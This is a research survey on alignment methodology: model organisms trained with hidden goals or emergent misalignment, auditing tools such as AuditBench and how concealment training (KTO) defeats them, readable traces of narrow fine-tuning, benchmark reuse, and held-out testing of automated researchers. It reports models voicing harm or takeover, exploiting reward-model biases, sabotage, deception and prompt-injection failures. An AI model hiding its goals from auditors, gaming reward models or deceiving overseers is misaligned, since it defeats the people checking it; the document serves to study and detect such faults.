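The researchers' own checks suggest that the task may have been unusually easy. Random directions usually made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with an obviously true answer, reached up to 98.7%. In some middle layers, whether a coding prompt would trigger the behavior was the largest source of variation in the model's internal state. The researchers cautioned that this could be an artifact of how they inserted the behavior, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might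 not have such a clear signal.

### Emergent misalignment and its datasets

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. Afterward, when asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said it wanted to harm people or take over the world, while models trained on secure code did not.

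The best-known results come from eight questions the team selected because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the problem occurs, but later researchers often reused the eight questions.

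Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated each completion's alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower each model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, in two runs with different seeds.

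| Model | First run | Second run | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671B) | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both runs |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both runs |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base model | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B base model | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |
| Seven others, 4B to 120B | – | – | Neither |

GPT-4o also became misaligned, with a gap of 2.38 points. So the original finding replicates, but only two of the twelve open models showed it consistently. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, though with so few large models it is hard to separate the effect of size from the effects of other differences.

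The effect also depended on the amount of training. In five of the seven runs where it was significant, Schreiber and Goldstein could avoid it by stopping training early, after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task.

Turner and colleagues (2025) made emergent misalignment easier to study by releasing datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, which also produce the effect in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Researchers still reuse the models trained on these datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that the medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

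At least one conclusion drawn from these three datasets turned out to be specific to them. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared the directions in models' internal states that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones. The directions were very similar across models trained on different datasets, which suggested a general representation of misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with more varied data. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a 32B OLMo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions.

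Results for the medical model differed just as much depending on which direction Li and colleagues removed. The model originally gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. This rate fell to 1.3% when they removed the model's own direction and rose to 15.3% when they removed the direction found in the insecure-code model.

They think the format of the data is part of the explanation. All three of Turner and colleagues' datasets consist of requests for advice, which resemble the test questions. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as code, it caused about half as much misalignment on average. Someone who used only the three public datasets could have repeated the original result many times without discovering its limits.

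It is also unclear how stable these models' misalignment is. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves when researchers ask the same question again, so one alarming answer is weak evidence of a lasting goal.

### The auditing game and its open replication

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams of people to find it. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, even in ways that users wouldn't want. Three of the four teams succeeded.

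*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original team trained the model. The team first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit most of these biases, leaving out a few to test whether it would exploit biases it had seen only in the documents. Finally, they taught the model to hide its goal from people who asked about it.

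The game showed that people can find a concealed goal, but four teams and one model are too few to tell which techniques were responsible. To find out, other researchers need similar models to study. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, which reproduces a different Anthropic experiment, calls the lack of access to Claude's weights and training details "a blocker" for follow-up work.

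Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the auditing-game model using Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They used the same documents but replaced the second training stage with DPO, which is easier to run. The new model also exploited biases left out of the DPO stage, so it had probably learned the general goal and not just specific habits. A version that used only supervised fine-tuning generalized less well.

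Two methods of getting the original model to reveal its hidden biases almost never worked on the replica. One has the model write the user's next message, which exposed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model. The other has the model continue a description of an assistant that is behaving strangely, which did so in 11.4%. The replica had a different base model and different training, so we can't say which change was responsible.

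A sparse autoencoder, the kind of feature dictionary that Gemma Scope provides, revealed a feature that was active when the replica exploited its biases. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues did not run a new game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the goal. Anthropic has since run another blind game with three versions of an internal model that it trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data.

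### AuditBench

Games with human players are hard to repeat because a team that knows the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

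Each behavior comes in four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and trained the model to hide it in two ways. They planted it with either 6,000 conversations, half of them showing the behavior, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests that had discovered it. The resulting models' answers often revealed the behavior when they were asked about it, so the researchers collected those answers and had a language model rewrite them to remove anything revealing. One concealment method fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), also penalizes the original answers and was more effective.

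The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and in most runs it also has one of twelve extra tools, which fall into three groups:

- Four *black-box* tools use only the target's text. The agent can write the start of the target's reply (prefilling), have the target write the user's next message, or have it continue plain text outside the chat format. The fourth tool supplies transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program.
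- Three *scaffolded* tools automate the first three of these by having another language model write many varied prompts.
- Five *white-box* tools use the target's internal state. They include sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal state in words. Two others change that state while the target is answering.

The agent ends by making ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language-model judge decides that at least one is right. This is a generous standard, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

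The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Scaffolded tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%, while the same techniques without scaffolding made no real difference. A white-box tool meant to make the target more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because targets admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between targets. The table shows the average change in success rate with the five white-box tools, compared with chat alone.

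| How the behavior was planted | Concealment training | Change in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Fine-tuning | +6.7 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Fine-tuning | +0.9 |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The best tool overall, scaffolded text completion, succeeded in more than 80% of runs on targets trained with documents. On targets trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse. A researcher who tested tools only on document-trained models would have recommended text completion with far too much confidence. Text completion may work so well on these models because they learned the behavior from plain text and the tool has them produce more of it.

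The rankings also depend on the agent. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Sparse autoencoders helped it find a model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but in other cases it saw relevant features and didn't work out what they meant. A more capable agent might get better results with the same tools.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

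A tool that succeeds on a model organism may have detected how researchers trained the model rather than the fault itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence for this objection in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 organisms, including models with false beliefs, models trained on Turner and colleagues' datasets and a model trained to love cats.

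They ran each organism and the model it came from on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's internal state from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the samples. They then translated these averages into words. For the organism trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", although the web text had nothing to do with finance. When they added the average difference to this organism's internal state while it answered a request for a joke, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

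An AI agent that had this information and could send five prompts identified at least the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms. An agent with 50 prompts but no access to the traces did so for 39%. Identifying the general subject was enough for the minimum passing grade, so an agent could pass by noticing that a model had been trained on financial text, without discovering that the model gives harmful advice. The agent with the traces earned a high grade, which required more specific findings, for only 30% of organisms.

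Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its error by representing cakes whatever the prompt. Removing the difference from the organisms made them worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better at predicting ordinary text, which supports this explanation. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces, so a fault that arose during such training would probably be harder to find with this method.

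### Attempts to make organisms more realistic

Minder and colleagues proposed correcting this by mixing ordinary text into the training data. In models with planted false beliefs, adding one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts already weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. But some models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

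Szablewski and colleagues tested mixing more carefully. They built 61 small organisms with three harmless quirks, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk clearly harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. Part of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw could therefore have come from weaker behavior, but this isn't certain because the two studies used different organisms and tools.

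Mixing training data can also hide a fault from the researchers who planted it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behavior. They seemed aligned on the standard questions but still behaved in misaligned ways when the prompt mentioned coding. A researcher who ran only the standard test would wrongly conclude that the model had no fault.

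Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against adding chat data routinely. They trained models with demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Their organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, and adding chat data made their written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons. They recommend training with DPO and then averaging the organism's weights with the original model's:

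$$\text{merged weights} = (1-q)\times\text{original} + q\times\text{organism}$$

In one model organism with an age bias, a merge with q = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before. Lowering q improved medical accuracy and made the reasoning more natural, but at 0.6 or below the bias became too weak to use.

Two other methods made quirks harder to find in Szablewski and colleagues' experiments. One was to put the quirk into the data for a normal stage of training instead of adding a separate stage at the end. The other, which takes much less compute, was to train a second model on a model organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these second models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

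Harder organisms are not necessarily more realistic, though. Nobody has a collection of naturally misaligned models with known faults to compare them with, and the models in this study had only about a billion parameters.

### Why researchers still need a known answer

The lack of natural cases is also the best reason to keep using model organisms, whose faults are known. When a tool reports a hidden goal in an ordinary model, researchers can't check whether the goal is really there, so they can't measure how often the tool misses faults or reports ones that don't exist.

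Narrow fine-tuning is sometimes worth studying in its own right. Cloud and Slocum, in *Narrow finetuning is different*, note that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models on narrow data and deploy them. They add that future misaligned models might share some properties with today's model organisms, such as a tendency to scheme that is visible even when the model isn't scheming. They still advise caution in extending results from narrow fine-tuning to other settings.

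Poor training can also make an organism's fault harder to find, so organisms are not always an easy first test, and failing on one does not necessarily rule a tool out. When Wang, Bau and Wallace reanalyzed 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, a tool that translates internal states into words worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. A tool that fails on an organism damaged by training could therefore still work on a model without that damage.

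Matched controls can help distinguish a planted fault from the other effects of training. If a tool flags the fault both in a model trained to misbehave and in a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers, it is probably detecting the effects of the prompts rather than the fault.

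## How concentrated reuse is and what it does to a field's conclusions

A quirk in one dataset does more damage when most of a field uses that dataset. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how concentrated dataset use was across machine learning, using Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to their datasets.

### Counting dataset use

Koch and colleagues grouped papers by task, such as image generation or machine translation, and studied 133 of the larger tasks. For each one, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If a task has n datasets, papers use dataset i a total of $x_i$ times, and the average is $\bar{x}$, the coefficient with their correction for small samples is

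$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar{x}}$$

The Gini coefficient of dataset reuse is the average difference between two datasets' use counts, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 if every dataset is used equally and 1 if one dataset gets all the use. Suppose papers use one dataset 17 times and four others twice each. The average difference is 6 and the average count is 5, so the coefficient is 6/10, or 0.60.

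That was also the median across real tasks by 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.11 between 2015 and 2020. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, where even its direction depended on the statistical model they chose.

The coefficient measures inequality, which is not quite the same as dependence. A task with only two datasets, used equally, scores 0 even though all its results depend on those two.

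Researchers also borrowed many datasets from other tasks. The table shows the figures for the median task in each area.

| | All tasks | Computer vision | Methodology | Natural language processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of use that went to borrowed datasets | 57.8% | 71.9% | 74.1% | 27.4% |
| Share of datasets made for the task itself | 62.5% | 53.3% | 52.6% | 76.0% |

Most tasks had more datasets of their own than borrowed ones, but papers used the borrowed ones more. Only 7.5% of image generation papers tested their models on a dataset made for that task. Language researchers borrowed much less, perhaps because text is easier to collect and label, though Koch and colleagues could not confirm this explanation.

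One analysis of 43,140 dataset uses in 26,535 papers assigned each dataset to its last author's institution. Just twelve institutions had produced the datasets behind more than half of those uses.

The counts are somewhat noisy, because the catalogue relied on volunteers and on software that searched papers for dataset names. Concentration isn't always bad. Koch and colleagues point out that a field needs to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it is any good.

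### What is known about alignment

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for alignment research. Existing reviews mostly count benchmarks, not how often researchers use them. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 AI safety benchmarks and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210, but most research could still depend on just five of them.

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024), a review of 144 open datasets for language-model safety, comes closest to counting reuse. It found that popular general benchmarks and developers' reports on new models used only a small fraction of these datasets. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from earlier ones, up from 10 of 43 in 2023. One dataset consists entirely of prompts from the harmless part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Two studies can therefore use differently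 named datasets that contain the same prompts.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about why researchers choose one benchmark over another. It studied 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks, prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) and hallucination. Benchmarks were cited more if their authors were prominent and if the code ran as released, but not if the code was better written. Citations are only a rough guide to use, and prominent researchers may have better ideas for benchmarks. Still, the result fits Fujimura's account of researchers choosing problems they could finish.

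Only 39% of the benchmarks had code that ran without changes. Users who have to repair the code may do it in different ways, so two papers that report results on the same benchmark may be based on slightly different tests.

### The argument that benchmarks narrowed AI

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks helped make building ever-larger deep learning models the dominant approach in AI. They call this a monoculture, after the practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. Their history draws on interviews, archives and quantitative analysis.

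Until the late 1980s, AI researchers judged each other's work mainly through peer review and debate, as most basic scientists do. They had many theories of intelligence but no agreed way to choose between them. They also promised too much. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* reports that in 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system.

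After years of disappointment, the US defense research agency DARPA began to organize research around shared tasks, with public training data, separate test data and a score. Funders could see progress, and newcomers knew what to aim for. But the score measured only predictive accuracy, so researchers had less reason to care whether a method was efficient or whether anyone could explain how it worked. Koch and Peterson think deep learning became dominant under this system because it benefited most from large datasets and faster computers. Technology companies had plenty of both, and their investment strengthened deep learning's position.

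Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks brought great gains. They say AI made its most dramatic progress after, and largely because, outsiders began to set its goals. They make a stronger case that research narrowed than that benchmarks caused the narrowing. Deep learning worked so well that it would probably have spread under most ways of judging research once computing became cheap.

The choice of benchmark tasks can also favor one kind of model more directly. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) warns that when a benchmark averages scores over many tasks, a model that does badly on just one may never look competitive.

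Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, focus on what a field loses when one kind of evaluation dominates. They borrow the term *exaptation* from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and became useful for another. For example, jaw bones in early mammals later became part of the ear. Similarly, the mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. An idea like that has to survive for years before anyone finds its best use, and Lotfi and colleagues argue that survival is harder when researchers must keep beating the latest score.

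They expect the harm to be greater in alignment. Whether a system is aligned depends on standards that people have to work out together and may never fully agree on, unlike whether a photograph contains a bird. If researchers settle on a benchmark too early, they may make rapid progress toward whichever definition of alignment became popular first.

Nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks may have prevented, and every idea Lotfi and colleagues use as an example eventually succeeded. They accept this, but reply that people protect endangered species without knowing which ones will turn out to matter. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers that found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. This is reasonable support for keeping some research outside the benchmark system, but it doesn't show how much of the narrowing benchmarks caused. Lotfi and colleagues also list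 computing costs and the structure of the industry as causes.

### Why rankings survived on ImageNet

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they have, surprisingly, worked. In theory, a test score reliably predicts performance on new data only if developers have not used the test to choose their models, but developers put test sets online and competed on them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories.

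Luck alone could distort results under these conditions. If 1,000 models each have a true accuracy of 75% and make independent errors on a test of 10,000 images, the best of them will score about 76.4% by chance. If other teams then copy that model, make small random changes and keep whichever version scores highest, scores could rise for years without any real improvement.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether this had happened. They tried to rebuild ImageNet, as Paullada and colleagues recounted, and also rebuilt CIFAR-10. They then tested models from about a decade of research on 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

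Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the new scores closely followed a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

Gains on the old test carried over to the new one, with each point of improvement on the old test corresponding to 1.1 points on the new. If years of competition had fitted models to the original images, the newest models should have lost the most on the new test, because their developers had added to all the earlier tuning.

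The drop most likely happened because the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues had at least ten workers look at each candidate image and say whether it matched its label. They then built three versions of the new test from the same pool of images.

| Average share of workers who accepted the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
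| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Small labeling decisions therefore moved the scores by 14 points. The experiment can't rule out that overfitting lowered every model's score by the same amount, since an equal drop would leave the models' order unchanged.

Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models from scratch on ImageNot, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. He concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because the scores don't transfer.

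That conclusion is well supported for models that differ clearly, but weaker for close competitors. The model that came first on the original ImageNet test came third on the new one, and the model that came fourth, only 0.4 points behind the leader on the original test, moved up to first.

### What twenty studies of one artifact can establish

To see why rankings can survive when scores do not, split a method's score on an artifact into four parts:

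$$\text{score} = \text{quality of method} + \text{ease of artifact} + \text{fit between them} + \text{noise}$$

When a researcher compares two methods on the same artifact, an easy artifact raises both scores by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. Among eight ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues list, accuracy fell by between 10.3 and 12.5 points. Most of the drop was therefore common to all the models, and only the remaining difference of about two points could affect their order.

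The fit between method and artifact doesn't cancel. Suppose 20 studies compare the same two methods. The noise in each study has a standard deviation of 0.5. Artifacts also differ in how much they favor one method over the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the researchers spread the studies evenly over k artifacts and average the results, the typical error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{k} + \frac{0.5^2}{20}}$$

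| Number of artifacts | Error with 20 studies | Error with unlimited studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Adding more studies on one artifact barely reduces the error, because they all share the same bias. Four studies on four different artifacts would have an error of 0.29, slightly lower than any number of studies on one artifact could reach.

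The researchers would also be too confident. If all 20 studies use the same artifact, their results vary only because of noise. The error estimated from that variation is about 0.11, but the real error is almost three times as large. If the two methods were equally good, a standard significance test on the average would still show a significant difference about half the time.

These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the artifacts' biases are unrelated. Artifacts that share prompts, annotators or a judge probably share some biases too. If the biases of the five artifacts had a correlation of 0.5, the error would be 0.26 instead of 0.17. Reward-model ensembles have the same weakness.

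A false conclusion of this kind could last until someone repeated the comparison on other material. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This is weak evidence, because the sample is tiny and nobody can replicate a new claim before it appears.

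### Whether Hardt's defense applies to alignment

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* separates three conclusions that people draw from benchmark results: that the results would hold on new data of the same kind, on other benchmarks, and for the task as people ordinarily understand it. For ImageNet, there is good evidence that rankings hold in the first two cases. The third depends on whether sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories is a fair version of image classification. People can argue about details, such as photographs that deserve several labels, but broadly agree on what it means to recognize a dog.

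Alignment research already has trouble with the second test. Models trained with SimPO and similar methods beat their supervised baseline on two automatic evaluations but lost to it on a third. An instruction to use Python helped a Qwen model but hurt a Llama model. But gold scores still rose and then fell when researchers replaced the policy, proxies and gold model. Broad patterns may therefore carry over better than rankings of similar methods, much as they did on ImageNet.

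The third test is harder because people disagree about what should be measured. Even if someone rebuilt a dataset of harmless responses with new annotators and got the same ranking of training methods, a person with a different idea of harm would have no reason to accept that ranking. Stable rankings show that a benchmark measures something consistently, but not whether it measures alignment.

This doesn't apply to questions of fact, such as whether an auditor found a goal that researchers had planted in a model or whether a program passes its tests. For these questions, Hardt's defense could work much as it does for photographs. It is least convincing for general claims that one model is more helpful or better aligned than another.

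Hardt doubts that benchmarks will keep working as well for language models. Developers train these models on huge collections of web text, so some models may have had more practice on a test than others. He thinks researchers can correct for this by training every model on the same task data before testing it. Two other problems are harder to fix. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. When a language-model judge is no better than the models it judges, even the best statistical correction for its bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

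Alignment benchmarks may also contain more mistakes than other benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated system to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found major problems in 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 13.2% of mathematics tasks. Mathematics problems usually have a single numerical answer, which makes them easier to write and grade. A faulty task does little harm to a comparison if it lowers every method's score equally, but it can change the result if the fault favors some methods over others.

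### What sixteen benchmarks leave out

Using several benchmarks doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps in 16 benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, Arena-Hard and RewardBench. Two outside coders read each benchmark's documentation and rated how fully the benchmark measures eight aspects of how people work with AI systems. They gave a 0 for aspects the benchmark does not score, a 1 for those it scores partly or incidentally, and a 2 for those it measures explicitly.

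All 16 benchmarks got a 0 for *verification support*, helping users check an answer, for example by citing sources or pointing out what is uncertain. Fifteen also got a 0 for *process steerability*, the user's control over how the model reaches its answer. τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, got a 1. The coders agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.87), so careless rating is unlikely to explain the result.

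This kind of omission doesn't cancel out when researchers compare training methods. If one method produces answers that are easier to check than another's, it gets no credit for this on any of the 16 benchmarks. In the calculation above, the omission would be a bias that using more of these benchmarks wouldn't remove.

How a benchmark's builders scored it mattered more than where its data came from. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, but it got a 0 for handling longer conversations and a 0 for building shared understanding with the user, while Chatbot Arena got a 1 for each. WildBench was built from more than a million real conversations, but it scores only single responses. Adding more realistic prompts would not fill the gap unless the scoring also changed.

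Vishwarupe and colleagues audited influential benchmarks rather than a random sample. Some of these benchmarks, such as MMLU-Pro, test knowledge and reasoning, so their lack of attention to verification support is unsurprising. The eight aspects come mostly from research on human–computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that a list based on concerns such as reward hacking would have produced a different audit. The finding about verification support is still useful because Wen and colleagues' experiments with time-limited evaluators suggest that people who can't check an answer are easier to mislead.

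A simpler example of a shared gap is language coverage. Röttger and colleagues found that 113 of their 144 safety datasets were only in English, and *AISafetyBenchExplorer* reports the same for 165 of its 195 benchmarks.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether measuring verification support would reveal differences between models. They gave three models four sets of instructions, one of which asked for help with checking the answer. Coders who didn't know which set the model had received then rated 180 conversations. With the set that asked for help with checking, Claude Opus 4.7's average rating for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33 with all four sets. Each combination of model and instructions had only about 15 conversations, but the difference is large, and Claude's improvement would not have raised its score on any of the 16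 benchmarks.

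## Practices that keep results comparable and reduce dependence on one artifact

One way to catch an artifact-specific result is to develop a method on one artifact and test it on another that was not used in development. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) did this on a large scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 as the researchers. Each agent tried to reduce one alignment failure, such as deception, in a small open model.

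Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier work and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It never saw the test questions. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{trained score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

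A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven progress. Closing 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gives a mean of 40%, and a single benchmark with no improvement makes the mean zero.

### How the researchers chose the held-out tests

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one benchmark that they never mentioned to the agents. It had to test the same mechanism as the others, since training a model not to lie under pressure from a user, for example, might not stop it from lying when its instructions tell it to. It also had to use new scenarios, a different subject or a different format, so that a method couldn't succeed by fitting the quirks of the benchmarks it was developed on.

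The table shows five of the ten pairings. The percentages come from another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | Optimized benchmarks | Gap closed on them | Held-out benchmark | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three parts of MASK | 82% | DeceptionBench | The incentive to deceive |
| Following instructions hidden in data | Open-Prompt-Injection, two parts of Tensor Trust | 79% | InjecAgent | The model acts as an agent with tools |
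| Power seeking | Two MACHIAVELLI scores, InstrumentalEval | 41% | Other MACHIAVELLI games | The games |
| Unsupported claims | RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact | 40% | SummEdits | The model checks summaries |
| Sycophancy | SycophancyEval, ELEPHANT | 26% | SYCON-Bench | The user pushes back over several turns |

The held-out power-seeking games are one of the less strict tests because they come from the same collection as the optimized games, so they can't reveal a quirk that the whole collection shares.

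### How much of the improvement carried over

The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. If the methods had made no difference there, all ten would improve by chance only about once in 1,000 attempts. The size of the gains is less clear, because the paper shows the held-out scores only in a chart, without giving the numbers.

Chen and colleagues report that a team of agents that optimized only for Open-Prompt-Injection closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two related benchmarks the team had not seen, its method closed 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%.

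They repeated this with three teams working on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each team optimized a different benchmark, and the typical agent closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on it. But the teams' winning methods changed the average score on the benchmarks they had not seen by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some methods had just made the model refuse more, and one model helped with only 6% of harmless requests. A separate check rejected such methods.

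Optimizing on a variety of benchmarks probably matters a great deal, because it makes a method less likely to fit the quirks of any one of them. A held-out test can reveal this kind of fitting after it has happened.

The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose which leading method to study further, so those scores were no longer an independent test of that method. For a separate test, they used Petri, the automated auditing program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented conversations to provoke the failure and rated the worst behavior from 1 to 10. For two failures, they audited methods from across the leaderboard.

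| Method's position on the optimized benchmarks | Deception (lower is safer) | Prompt injection (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Above that, the optimized score kept rising but the audit result improved little further, much as gold scores level off while proxy scores rise. However, four methods per failure are too few to establish a plateau. The audit may also miss some of the same problems the agents miss, since Claude models served as the agents and also ran the audit.

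The held-out tests could not show whether training had damaged other abilities. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers' capability check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In one version of the paper, they write that the methods preserve general capability. In the other, they write that the methods "largely" do, which fits these figures better.

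Holding out a benchmark also takes work. The researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark, and they had to keep the held-out data where the agents could not access it. When they couldn't find a suitable second benchmark, they split one in two.

### Why automatic scoring matters more when AI does the research

The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers Chen and colleagues recruited for comparison cost $150. When trying methods is this cheap, a good test can become the scarcest part of a project. Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached this conclusion in an earlier Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Their agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. On chat preferences, the agents recovered 97% of the performance lost by using the weaker labels, compared with 23% for two researchers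 who spent a week tuning existing methods.

That success only partly carried over. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding. One worked on both, but the other failed on coding. When they tried a method on a much larger Claude model with Anthropic's production system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance.

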